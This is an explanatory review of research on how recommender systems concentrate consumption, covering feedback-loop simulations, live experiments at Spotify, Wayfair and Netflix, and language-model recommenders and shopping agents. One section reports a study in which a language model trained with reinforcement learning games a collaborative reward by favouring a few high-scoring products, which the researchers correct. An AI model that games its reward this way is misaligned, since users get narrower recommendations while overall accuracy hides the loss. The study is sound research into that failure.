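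The researchers trained eight algorithms on the first months of data, then simulated the next two years day by day, retraining each algorithm every month. Simulated users consumed as many items each day as the real users had. For each item, a user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The chance of using the list, called the adoption rate, was 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. For independent choices, 40% of the options were items popular with everyone, 40% were the user's own past favourites and 20% were unfamiliar items.

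On the Amazon data, higher adoption generally made total purchases more concentrated. Concentration rose most with SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items. After two years, its collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 if nobody used the recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. When adoption went from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while those of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Judging by their names, the items are kinds of product, so the results may not apply to competition between brands of coffee.

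Much of the rise in concentration probably comes from the algorithm rather than the loop. In tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 Amazon items (1.7%). If all purchases were spread evenly over 25 items, the Gini coefficient would already be 0.98. The three algorithms with the lowest coverage at the start (SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2) also had the steepest rises in concentration. SGL, the most accurate algorithm on the Amazon data, covered 71% of the items. Barlacchi and colleagues report no runs in which people followed recommendations from a system that never retrained, so the effect of the loop is hard to separate from the effect of a recommender that covered few items from the start.

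The same recommendation method can have quite different effects on shopping and on music. On Last.fm, collective concentration changed only mildly. The average overlap between users' histories rose by at most 15% from no adoption of recommendations to full adoption, while on Amazon it more than doubled for the three narrowest algorithms. The most popular artists on Last.fm gained almost no new listeners, and most of their extra plays came from people who already listened to them. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, brought new listeners to niche artists.

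At the end of the two years, individuals who used recommendations more had spread their consumption more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But individual diversity fell over time with every algorithm and at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the diversity paradox comes largely from comparing adoption rates at a single moment. In their view, following recommendations gives people more variety at first, and then the loop gradually reduces it.

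The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. Individual diversity fell even at a 0% adoption rate, when nobody followed a recommendation. Part of the fall may also come from the measure, which is a Gini coefficient across the items in a person's history. Suppose a listener plays her favourite band nine times a month and tries one new band once a month. Her habits don't change, but her Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 after one month to 0.81 after ten, because her favourite band then has 90 plays and the ten new bands she has tried have one each.

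The measure can also change without users discovering much that is new. With SpectralCF, Last.fm users spread their plays more evenly, but mostly among artists they already knew, so Barlacchi and colleagues don't count this as exploration.

Collective concentration rose over the two years in both datasets, but more and more slowly. As in the example with two songs, the loop seems to push concentration towards a limit instead of driving everyone towards a single item.

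### Whether corrections last

A method that reduces popularity bias in a one-off test may be useless in practice if the loop restores the bias after every correction. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested this possibility over about 50 rounds with eight algorithms, a popularity-ranked list and four datasets. In each round, every simulated user got 30 recommendations and picked one at random. The researchers then retrained the system on the enlarged data.

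Without correction, recommendations almost always became more concentrated. On data from the product-review site Epinions, the average popularity of recommended items rose by much more than one rating per round. Random recommendations would have raised it by about one, because each round added about one rating per item.

They then tried two ways of reordering the recommendations. xQuAD moves less popular items up the list, while calibration reorders it to match the mix of popular and unpopular items in each user's history. On the larger MovieLens dataset, both kept reducing popularity bias throughout the simulation, although they needed high settings to have much effect. Both often did little on the sparser Epinions data, where the average item had fewer ratings. xQuAD was often better than calibration at bringing in unpopular items, possibly because calibration is based on the user's history,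 which the loop has already made more mainstream.

This is encouraging, but it shows only that the corrections kept working while they were in use. Holzleitner and colleagues reapplied them in every round and did not test whether the benefits would last if a service switched the corrections off.

### Competition between sellers

The loop can also affect prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, model a market and find that recommenders can concentrate sales, raise prices and let platforms manipulate recommendations to their own advantage. Calvano (2026), in *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, finds that concentration and prices are higher with recommenders than when consumers search by themselves, but that consumers also find products that suit them better and spend less on searching.

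One plausible reason for the higher prices is that people compare fewer products. Someone looking for a kettle without recommendations might check five and notice that one is cheaper. If she buys the first recommendation instead, a rival seller gains little by cutting its price, unless the recommender takes price into account. She may still be better off if the kettle suits her and she saves an hour of searching, so higher prices alone don't show that recommendations harm shoppers.

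New sellers face a further problem because they have no sales history. In the two-song example, a newcomer could never catch up if half the visitors followed recommendations for the leader, even if everybody else preferred the newcomer. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, argue that such barriers can arise even when a platform honestly tries to recommend what each customer wants. They also describe a simulation by Castellini and others in which recommenders made it harder for new sellers to enter. They note that an earlier version of the Calvano work covered only one type of recommender, matrix factorisation, so its results may not hold for others.

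### How far to trust the simulations

Simulations let researchers rerun the same period with different recommenders, which no real service can do. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that simulations are also easy to reproduce but rest on strong assumptions. The most important one, about how people choose, differs in every study.

| Simulation | How simulated people choose |
|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | From products they know, with a temporary boost for the recommended one |
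| Chaney and colleagues | The new item with the best combination of appeal and position |
| Mansoury and colleagues | One film from the list, usually near the top |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | From the list at a fixed rate, otherwise from popular, familiar and unfamiliar items |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | One of 30 recommendations at random |

Some of these rules make concentration more likely. If simulated people can choose only from the recommended list, a narrow list will narrow what they consume. Real people also search by name, hear about things from friends and ignore recommendations that look wrong. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave simulated customers a very strong dislike of buying the same thing repeatedly, the discounting filter made sales less concentrated instead of more. Researchers based some details on real behaviour, such as the effect of position on clicks, but none of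 these studies checked its simulated choices against a live experiment, which Zielnicki and colleagues did for Netflix.

The datasets are another weakness. Barlacchi and colleagues' 366 Last.fm listeners used the site regularly for years and may respond to recommendations differently from casual listeners. MovieLens ratings come from a site that already recommends films, so a simulation based on them starts partway through a loop. Most of these simulations also have a fixed catalogue. On a real service, new releases keep arriving and old hits fade, which should limit how long any one item can stay ahead.

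The simulated algorithms come from academic research and are simpler than large commercial systems. Netflix, for example, randomly varies its recommendations, which gives it information about titles that the loop might otherwise hide. Commercial systems also promote new releases and pursue several goals at once. They could amplify popularity less than the simulated systems, or more if they optimise more strongly for immediate clicks.

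BPR concentrated recommendations fastest in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, was one of the three most concentrating algorithms on Barlacchi and colleagues' Amazon data, and had an especially strong popularity bias on Holzleitner and colleagues' Epinions data. This pattern deserves more confidence because the three studies used different choice rules. All three also found large differences between algorithms, which is good evidence that a service can influence how strongly its loop favours popular items.

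The simulations are much less useful for predicting the size of the effect on a particular service, and field experiments have found effects in opposite directions. Field experiments can also miss part of the feedback loop's effect, however many people take part. If a service gives half its users a new recommender and then trains both the old and new versions on everyone's choices, the new recommender also changes what the comparison group sees.

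## What experiments on live platforms found

Recommender systems have concentrated consumption in some live experiments and spread it out in others, depending largely on what the comparison group received. In an online shop, purchases were more concentrated among visitors who saw simple recommendations than among visitors who saw none. On Spotify and Wayfair, personal recommendations spread attention more widely than lists of popular items did. At Netflix, a recommender that engineers kept improving spread viewing more widely than a frozen earlier version.

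All these experiments assigned users to groups at random, so the groups were alike on average before they saw different recommendations. Unlike simulations, the experiments also recorded what real people chose.

### An online shop with and without recommendations

In August 2013, a large North American retailer tested two recommendation panels on its Canadian website for two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar analysed the results in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017; journal version 2019), which covers 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. On product pages, one group saw items that people who viewed the product had also viewed, and another saw items that its buyers had also bought. A control group of 876,301 visitors saw neither panel. Both panels used a standard form of collaborative filtering and usually showed six products.

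Visitors who saw either panel bought about 5% more items each than the control group, and their combined purchases were more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar calculated the Gini coefficient across the shop's 963 product subcategories. It was higher with either panel than without one, and highest with the panel based on purchases. A smaller group of shoppers leaves more subcategories without sales, which by itself raises the Gini coefficient, so Lee and Hosanagar averaged the control group's results over 1,000 random samples to allow for its larger size.

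Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but sales of popular products grew faster, so the niche share fell and sales became more concentrated. For example, if niche sales rose from 100 to 102 while popular sales rose from 900 to 950, the niche share would drop from 10% to 9.7%.

The recommendations led people to new kinds of product, but they led similar people to the same ones. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted that this could make individuals' purchases more varied and total sales less varied. Lee and Hosanagar confirmed that total sales became less varied but found no clear change in the variety of individuals' purchases.

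The experiment could hardly have detected such a change, because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks. Across the 963 subcategories, a buyer's Gini coefficient is about 0.999 after buying one item and about 0.998 after buying two from different subcategories.

Two weeks was also too short to learn much about the feedback loop. The retailer retrained both systems every three days, but about three quarters of the visitors saw no panel, so most of the new data came from people the recommendations hadn't influenced. The rise in concentration was probably mostly a direct effect of the panels.

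### Personal recommendations and lists of popular items

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the platform. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, every user had a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. A neural network chose the treatment group's podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

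Personal recommendations increased podcast streams per user by 29%, because the share of people who tried a podcast rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. Listening was also spread more evenly across podcasts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.642 for the top 1,000, compared with 0.692 in the control group.

Holtz and colleagues studied the types of podcast that people played, using Spotify's 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual listening was 11.5% less diverse with personal recommendations. But listeners differed more from one another, by 6% on the researchers' measure, and the group's listening as a whole was more varied.

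The individual result is weaker than it sounds, because the average listener streamed only about 1.6 podcasts in the control group and 1.5 in the treatment group, so much of the measured diversity could come from how podcasts are labelled. Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure individual diversity. One podcast in the study, *World's Best Parents*, has four category tags, and they divided each stream of it equally among the four. Someone who played only that podcast would score ln 4, or about 1.39, while someone who played only one podcast with a single tag would score 0. Personal recommendations may have reduced the average score partly by leading people to podcasts with fewer tags, and the researchers say they can't tell how much this mattered.

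The comparison also includes people who listened only because of the personalized recommendations, and their tastes may differ from other listeners'. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group and still found that individual diversity fell.

Personal recommendations also increased streams from other parts of the app by 10%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have changed what people looked for on their own. A simpler possibility is that people found podcasts on the home screen and later returned to them through search or their library. The differences between the groups faded quickly after the experiment. But Spotify first removed the row and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so the later data can't show what months of different recommendations would have done.

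Holtz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen on a news website, in which personalisation reduced individual diversity, including in sections of the site that weren't personalised.

### Small sellers at Wayfair

The longest of these experiments took place at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, compared personalised product rankings with bestseller rankings for 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. Zuber works for Wayfair. Both groups saw bestsellers on a first visit because the shop had no information about these shoppers. On later visits, someone in the personalised group who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see more blue chairs near the top, while the other group still saw bestsellers.

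Wayfair sells more than 30,000 dining chairs and shows 48 on a page, so position matters a great deal. When rankings were personalised, the 50 most popular chairs had a median position of 74, halfway down the second page. Products from small sellers moved up by a median of 241 positions. Across the site, personalisation made products from small and niche sellers 15% more likely to appear near the top, and these sellers earned up to 87% more than with bestseller rankings.

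Shoppers in the personalised group were also 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns and repeat purchases are better evidence of benefit than clicks or sales, since people generally return furniture because they are disappointed with it.

Korganbekova and Zuber then retrained the ranking system with only the last seven days of each shopper's history, to imitate a privacy rule in Apple's Safari browser. The system's predictions became nearly 50% less accurate, and it favoured popular products more. In simulations, which depend on a model of how people shop, small sellers' revenue fell by 8.6%, while large sellers were hardly affected. The results support the idea that recommenders default to popular items when they have too little information about individual tastes.

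Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia (2023) also studied a randomised comparison of personalised and bestseller rankings, at a retailer that Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Personalisation led shoppers to search and buy more. Although personalisation is meant to save effort, a better list also makes it more worthwhile to keep looking. Morozov and colleagues estimate that shoppers benefited overall, even though the ranking system gave some weight to the retailer's profits.

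### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Netflix regularly tests individual changes to its recommender, but small improvements in separate tests don't necessarily add up. It therefore sometimes runs a "holdback", in which a small share of members keep an old version while everyone else gets each new change. Aridor and colleagues analysed a 60-day holdback with 8,559,252 subscribers, run between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The treatment group got the normal service, which engineers kept updating with better ways of learning from existing data. None of the changes aimed to promote less popular titles.

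The researchers ranked titles by total plays and called the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail and the bottom half the long tail. A catalogue of 7,000 titles, roughly the number available in the US, would have 350 superstars, 3,150 middle-tail titles and 3,500 long-tail titles.

In the treatment group, recommendations shifted from superstars to the middle tail, and the long tail's share barely changed. Plays followed the same pattern. The HHI was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays. These reductions are equivalent to going from 100 equally popular titles to about 106 for recommendations and about 101.2 for plays.

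A smaller change in plays makes sense, because members can search for a hit by name or continue a series regardless of what Netflix recommends. Two months of routine work also can't be expected to change viewing drastically. Still, the results contradict the theory that easier search helps hits and niche products at the expense of everything in between.

The middle tail is a broad group here, including both the 400th most popular title, which many people would recognise, and the 3,400th, which a physical shop might not stock. With a different cut-off, part of the gain would count towards the long tail. Aridor and colleagues also divided the titles into 20 equal groups by popularity and found the same overall pattern.

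Members in the treatment group also watched slightly more.

| Measure | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Total plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per member | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Individual and aggregate diversity rose together, at least if individual diversity means the number of different titles each person plays. The effects on engagement were stable or grew over the 60 days, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain them.

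It is less clear whether people watched titles they liked better. Members found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least 15 minutes on the first day, and the increase was the same at thresholds of 30 and 45 minutes. They also gave 0.57% more thumbs up. But the share of titles watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs up. The shares watched for at least 15 and at least 45 minutes didn't change detectably.

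The updated recommender helped members find more titles worth watching, but the average title they played was no better. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra titles lowered the average, since people generally choose less suitable titles as they play more of them. They tried to correct for this but couldn't establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches than the old ones.

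### A model of why the middle tail gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model that has one superstar, one middle-tail title and one long-tail title. Each viewer has a favourite among the three. The recommender tries to identify it, and recommends the superstar when it fails. If p is the share of viewers whose favourite is a given title and q is the chance that the recommender identifies those viewers correctly, then

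share of recommendations for the middle-tail title = p × q.

The same formula applies to the long-tail title, with its own p and q. The superstar gets all the remaining recommendations, including those for viewers whose real favourite the system missed.

Suppose 50% of viewers like the superstar best, 30% prefer the middle-tail title and 20% prefer the long-tail title. Better technology raises the chance of identifying a middle-tail fan from 60% to 70%, but a long-tail fan only from 10% to 12%, because there is so little data on the long-tail title.

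| Title | Recommendations before | Recommendations after |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 80% | 76.6% |
| Middle tail | 18% | 21% |
| Long tail | 2% | 2.4% |

The superstar is still overrepresented, since it gets over three quarters of the recommendations and is the favourite of only half the viewers.

Aridor and colleagues assume that the middle tail gains most, but their model doesn't prove it. They justify the assumption with their Bayesian recommender, whose signals of taste are weaker for titles with less data. The Netflix results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it didn't vary how much data each title had.

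The model also explains why total viewing rises. A viewer compares each title with doing something else, which has a value of 0. A recommendation adds a bonus to the title's value, which can raise it above 0 and lead someone to watch who would otherwise have done something else.

The first viewer values the middle-tail title at 3 and the superstar at 2. If Netflix recommends the superstar, its score rises to 4 and she watches it. If Netflix recommends the middle-tail title instead, she watches that, which she likes better. Her total viewing is the same either way.

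The second viewer values the middle-tail title at −1 and the superstar at −4. Recommending the superstar raises its score only to −2, so he does something else. Recommending the middle-tail title raises its score to 1, so he watches it, and engagement goes up.

All the extra engagement in the model comes from people like the second viewer, who would rather do something else without the recommendation's bonus. He is better off if the bonus represents being spared a search, but perhaps not if it only represents the attention drawn by a large picture at the top of the screen.

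### How concentrated viewing would be with older methods

The holdback compares two versions of a modern recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues used their statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate what would happen with much simpler methods, and calculated two measures of concentration for each method.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in HHI | Change in Gini coefficient |
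|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Popularity-ranked list | +42.5% | −0.1% |

Matrix factorisation recommends different titles to different people, but it concentrated viewing almost as much as giving everyone the same popularity-ranked list. If viewing is now as concentrated as it would be if spread evenly over 100 titles, that number would fall to 73 under matrix factorisation and 70 under the popularity-ranked list. A system can therefore tailor its lists to individuals and still choose most of the titles from the same small group.

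The model estimates that replacing Netflix's current recommendations with random titles would reduce engagement by 16% and spread viewing only slightly more widely. It predicts that people would still find many of the hits by themselves, so even extreme changes to the recommendations couldn't remove most of the concentration.

The Gini coefficient hardly changes in any of these cases because it depends on how far viewing moves through the popularity ranking. Suppose the top title in a catalogue of 7,000 rises from 5% to 10% of viewing, and the extra 5% comes from titles that rank about 100 places lower. The Gini coefficient rises by about 0.0014 (2 × 0.05 × 100 ÷ 7,000). The HHI rises by about 0.0075 (0.10² − 0.05²), or around 75% if it started at 0.01. Someone who looked only at the Gini coefficient would conclude that the choice of recommender makes almost no difference to concentration.

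The matrix factorisation result needs some caution because Zielnicki and colleagues' untuned version doesn't represent any particular system that Netflix used. The estimates also come from simulations, in which going from matrix factorisation to the current system reduced the HHI by about 27% and increased engagement by about 4%. In the holdback, two months of real improvements achieved about a twentieth of each change. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the simulated effects are at least plausible.

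### Why the studies disagree

The comparison group explains much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Recommendations tested | Compared with | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | Basic collaborative filtering | No recommendations | More concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | Neural network | Podcasts popular with similar users | Less concentrated |
| Korganbekova and Zuber | Personalised rankings | Bestsellers | Small sellers gained |
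| Aridor and colleagues | Updated recommender | The same recommender, frozen | Less concentrated |

These results could all be true of a single service. In the Netflix simulations, matrix factorisation looks harmful compared with random lists and slightly helpful compared with a popularity-ranked list. Random lists aren't the same as no recommendations, but neither random lists nor the absence of recommendations pushes people towards hits.

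Newer algorithms probably also matter. The retailer in Lee and Hosanagar's study used a method from 2001, while Netflix now uses models that learn more from the same data. No experiment on a live service has tested a 2001 method and a current one against the same control group, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from the holdback and the simulations.

The size of the catalogue may matter because it affects how much data there is on each item. During the retailer's experiment, visitors made 41,266 purchases across 82,290 products, or about one purchase for every two products, but they viewed each product roughly 40 times on average. With so few purchases, a system has little data on anything except the popular items, which may be why the panel based on purchases concentrated sales more than the one based on views. Netflix has a much smaller catalogue and an enormous audience,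 so it has enough data to find viewers for moderately popular titles. A service with millions of songs might get quite different results from the same algorithm.

Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Lee and Hosanagar's partly to how each study measured diversity. This could explain the disagreement about individuals, since Lee and Hosanagar counted product subcategories and Holtz and colleagues counted podcast tags. It doesn't explain the disagreement about total consumption, because Holtz and colleagues still found that personal recommendations reduced concentration when they calculated a Gini coefficient for individual podcasts, much as Lee and Hosanagar did for products. The studies' different control groups are a better explanation for that disagreement.

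The choice of measure affects how large the effects seem. Lee and Hosanagar's changes in the Gini coefficient, Netflix's changes in the HHI and the gains of small sellers at Wayfair can't be compared directly.

The experiments also varied widely in length, from two weeks at Spotify to two years at Wayfair. Korganbekova and Zuber mention a similar experiment at Alibaba that lasted only seven hours. Short experiments can measure how people respond to a new list, but they miss slower changes, such as people getting tired of similar recommendations or sellers changing what they offer. Two years is long enough for some of these changes to appear, though the Wayfair experiment overlapped with the pandemic, when people may have bought furniture for unusual reasons.

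### What the Netflix experiment leaves open

The holdback is strong evidence about the effect of Netflix's updates, because it was large and randomised. It doesn't show whether viewing is more concentrated with Netflix's recommender than it would be with none. Both groups had a mature recommender, so any effect that the two versions share cancels out. Even if recommendations had raised the HHI by 30% in both groups before the experiment, the updates could still have reduced it by 1.2% in the treatment group.

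A control group with no recommender would be hard to create at Netflix. A shop can remove a recommendation panel from a product page and leave the rest unchanged, but Netflix's homepage consists mostly of recommendations, so the company would have to replace them with something else. An alphabetical list would favour titles that begin with A, and a list of new releases would favour recent titles. Researchers therefore have to decide which alternative is the relevant comparison, and the measured effect of the recommender will depend partly on that choice.

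The two groups in the holdback also influenced each other. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that a control group is never completely isolated from the choices of people who get different recommendations. Most Netflix members had the updated recommender, so members in the control group may have heard about middle-tail titles from friends who had it. The frozen system may also have learned from viewing that the updated system had influenced. Both effects would make the groups more alike, so the experiment may underestimate how much the updates spread viewing across titles.

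Everyone who wrote the Netflix study worked for the company during the project, and Netflix benefits if people believe its recommender supports a wide range of titles. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers do report the slight falls in two measures of match quality. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and companies can choose which results to publish. Pappalardo and colleagues note that platforms run such tests routinely but give external researchers little access to the results.

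Company researchers also took part in the Spotify and Wayfair studies. Lee and Hosanagar both worked at universities, and theirs was the only one of the four experiments that found more concentration. Their control group saw no recommendations, which may be enough to explain the different result, but it would be easier to rule out company influence if independent researchers could run the same comparison on several services.

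## Language models and shopping agents as recommenders

The recommenders in those experiments learned from records of what people had played or bought on a single service. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can suggest a film without such records. Some people now also let AI agents choose products for them. Popularity affects these recommendations too, though partly for different reasons.

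### Three ways a language model can recommend

When someone asks a language model for a good film without describing their tastes, the model relies on what it learned in training, so it is more likely to name titles that people often write about. Those titles aren't necessarily the most watched on a streaming service. Critics may have discussed a silent classic for a century although few people watch it, and a reality show with a huge audience may have inspired little writing.

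In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested small models that anyone can download. They asked each model to pick 20 films from a list of 500 for a user described by one attribute, such as nationality, or not described at all. Users with no description got mostly Western films, much like users described as Western. But the 500 films were among the highest rated on IMDb, so the list itself may have been mostly Western.

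The second way is to put her history in the prompt. The model can then connect the films she liked through their directors, genres or moods. It doesn't need data on other viewers, so a film with few plays isn't automatically at a disadvantage. But the model will have learned less about films that few people write about. Some services instead use a language model to reorder a shortlist from an ordinary recommender, but then it can't add films that the shortlist left out.

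The third way is to train the model further on a platform's data. The model then learns what the platform's users do, but the data has the same skew towards popular items that affects other recommenders.

Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, gave dozens of models more than 38,000 questions based on film and shopping data. About 75% of the time, the best models correctly identified items that people often consume together. When they had to match users with items as a trained neural recommender would, they succeeded only 13% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten options. They had learned a lot about which items go together but little about the patterns in individual behaviour that collaborative filtering uses.

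### How popular ChatGPT's recommendations are

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of films, artists or books that real users liked. They asked for 50 recommendations per user, analysed the top ten and compared them with those of other recommenders. These are some of the results for MovieLens, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

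| Recommender | Average ratings per recommended film | Different films recommended | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity-ranked list | 182 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Matrix factorisation | 163 | 94 | 0.20 |
| RP3β | 100 | 744 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 553 | 0.18 |

RP3β is a form of collaborative filtering designed to balance accuracy and diversity. The films GPT-4 recommended were slightly less popular on average than RP3β's, so GPT-4 looks less biased toward popular films by that measure. But its recommendations look more concentrated when measured by coverage, because it recommended fewer different films across all users. It was also much less accurate than RP3β.

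For music, GPT-4 recommended 944 of the 1,507 artists, compared with 831 for RP3β, and the artists it recommended were about a third less popular. For books, GPT-4 was more than twice as accurate as RP3β but recommended only 1,004 of the 2,234 titles, compared with 1,888 for RP3β. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favours popular items, though far less than a popularity-ranked list does.

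In this study, novelty means recommending relevant items that people probably wouldn't have found by themselves. GPT-4 had the highest novelty score for books, but for films it scored well below RP3β, partly because only relevant items count and its film recommendations were less accurate.

In *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that language models inherit and amplify popularity bias. When asked for a diverse list, the models mostly recommended other popular films from a wider range of genres, and their recommendations became less accurate. Explicitly asking for less popular films helped somewhat, but people with niche tastes still got too few of them.

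Hu also found signs of another kind of popularity bias. Less popular films accounted for 15.4% of the models' correct answers on MovieLens and 40.0% of their wrong ones. If half of all answers were correct, the models would be right 28% of the time on less popular films and 59% of the time on popular ones. For Amazon products, the shares were much closer, with less popular items making up 38.6% of correct answers and 44.5% of wrong ones. These figures suggest that the models are less reliable on obscure films, which isn't the same as recommending popular films too often.

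Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. A model that answers an open request can name any famous film, while one that chooses from Hu's short list is limited to the options on it. The results also depend on what the model is compared with. GPT-4's recommended books were less popular than RP3β's, but more than five times as popular as those from a simple method that matched books by genre and author.

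The catalogue also affects the results. Di Palma and colleagues removed items with fewer than ten interactions, which left out the most obscure ones. They also excluded ChatGPT's suggestions from outside the catalogue, although none of these appeared in the top ten.

The models may also have been trained on the test data. Di Palma and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a larger MovieLens dataset, which could make it seem better at predicting tastes than it is. All the models in these comparisons are now old. The results are good evidence that language models don't simply recommend the biggest hits, but a poor guide to how today's models compare with today's recommenders.

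### When another recommender marks the answers

Further training can make a language model's recommendations much narrower. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, studied a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different outputs and training makes those with high rewards more likely. They trained a small language model on Amazon customers' purchase histories to predict each customer's next product.

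They then had the language model suggest 16 products at a time for a customer. A separate collaborative filtering model, which never changed, scored each suggestion for that customer, and this score was the reward. The scores are useful because they distinguish sensible suggestions from silly ones even when the customer's next purchase was neither.

After this training, the number of different beauty products that the language model ranked first for at least one customer fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy hardly changed, with the customer's next product appearing in the top ten 8.51% of the time before the training and 8.43% afterwards. On sports products, the number ranked first fell from 840 to 169, and accuracy dropped from 4.73% to 4.18%.

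The scoring model recommended a wider range of products when it ranked the beauty catalogue directly for the same customers, putting 3,407 different ones first. Training the language model with random rewards left its count almost unchanged at 1,313. The collapse therefore came from using these particular scores as rewards, not from the scoring model or reinforcement learning alone.

Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

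score of a product for a customer = the product's average score across customers + a remainder specific to this customer.

In an invented example, the scoring model gives two customers these scores:

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Face cream | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The shampoo earns the higher reward for both customers. Subtracting each product's average reward leaves Ana with −1 for the shampoo and +2 for the face cream, and Ben with +1 and −2. The language model then earns more by suggesting face cream to Ana and shampoo to Ben.

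The researchers then trained the language model on each part separately. "Standardised remainder" in the table is a second correction. The rule-based reward is simpler and mainly checks whether a suggestion matches the customer's actual next product.

| Reward (beauty products) | Different products ranked first | Next product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.51% |
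| Full score | 837 | 8.43% |
| Average only | 32 | 3.18% |
| Remainder only | 1,830 | 8.13% |
| Standardised remainder | 1,915 | 8.18% |
| Rule-based | 1,659 | 8.76% |

Training on the averages alone left only 32 different products in first place across 15,750 customers. Doubling the average's weight in the full score reduced the count from 837 to 358, and each reduction in its weight raised the count. These results are strong evidence that the average contributes to the collapse, but the researchers did not determine how much of the original collapse it explains.

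A likely reason is that a product with a high average earns a good reward for almost any customer, so the language model can do well by learning a few such products instead of how thousands of customers differ. A high average is related to popularity but not quite the same, and the products that lost their first places were generally less popular than those that kept them.

The first correction subtracts each product's average score, which Li and colleagues estimated from 4,000 customer histories before reinforcement learning began. The second also divides the remainder by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the product's scores vary between customers. Without this step, a product whose scores vary a lot can still get large rewards. With it, a product with a remainder of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 gets a reward of 0.5, while one with a remainder of 1.5 and a standard deviation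 of 1 gets 1.5. Among sports products, subtracting the average raised the number ranked first from 169 to 699, and also dividing by the standard deviation raised it to 1,652.

When a customer's next purchase was a moderately popular product, training on the full score made the model 9% to 56% less likely to include it in its top ten, depending on the setting. Overall accuracy on beauty products did not reveal this loss. The second correction made the model 1.3 to 2.8 times as likely to include these purchases as it was with the full score.

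Subtracting the average can also discard useful information. In the example, Ana's predicted score for the shampoo was still slightly higher, so she may prefer it. For beauty products, the model was slightly less accurate with either correction than with the full score. The simpler rule-based reward was more accurate than either correction in three of the four main settings, so a platform may have little reason to use the more complicated scores.

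All these tests used data on past purchases and small language models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody showed the recommendations to customers.

### Agents that choose a product

A recommender usually offers several options, but a shopping agent may choose just one. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to find out what agents pick. It sold eight products in each of eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The products appeared in two rows of four, in random order each time. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person, with no other requirements.

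Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. An even split would have given each watch 12.5%. None of the three models chose the Amazon Basics stapler or the Arrow stapler.

These shares don't predict what would happen in a real market, where customers would ask for different things. An agent that gets the same request hundreds of times should often give the same answer, and a perfect agent might always buy the one stapler that best suits a typical person. The experiment is more informative about what happens when many people use the same model and tell their agents very little.

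In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues also varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels at random. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose most. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection from 4.5% to around 20%. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced the effect for Gemini. Position still affected the models' choices when they got a plain text list instead of a web page.

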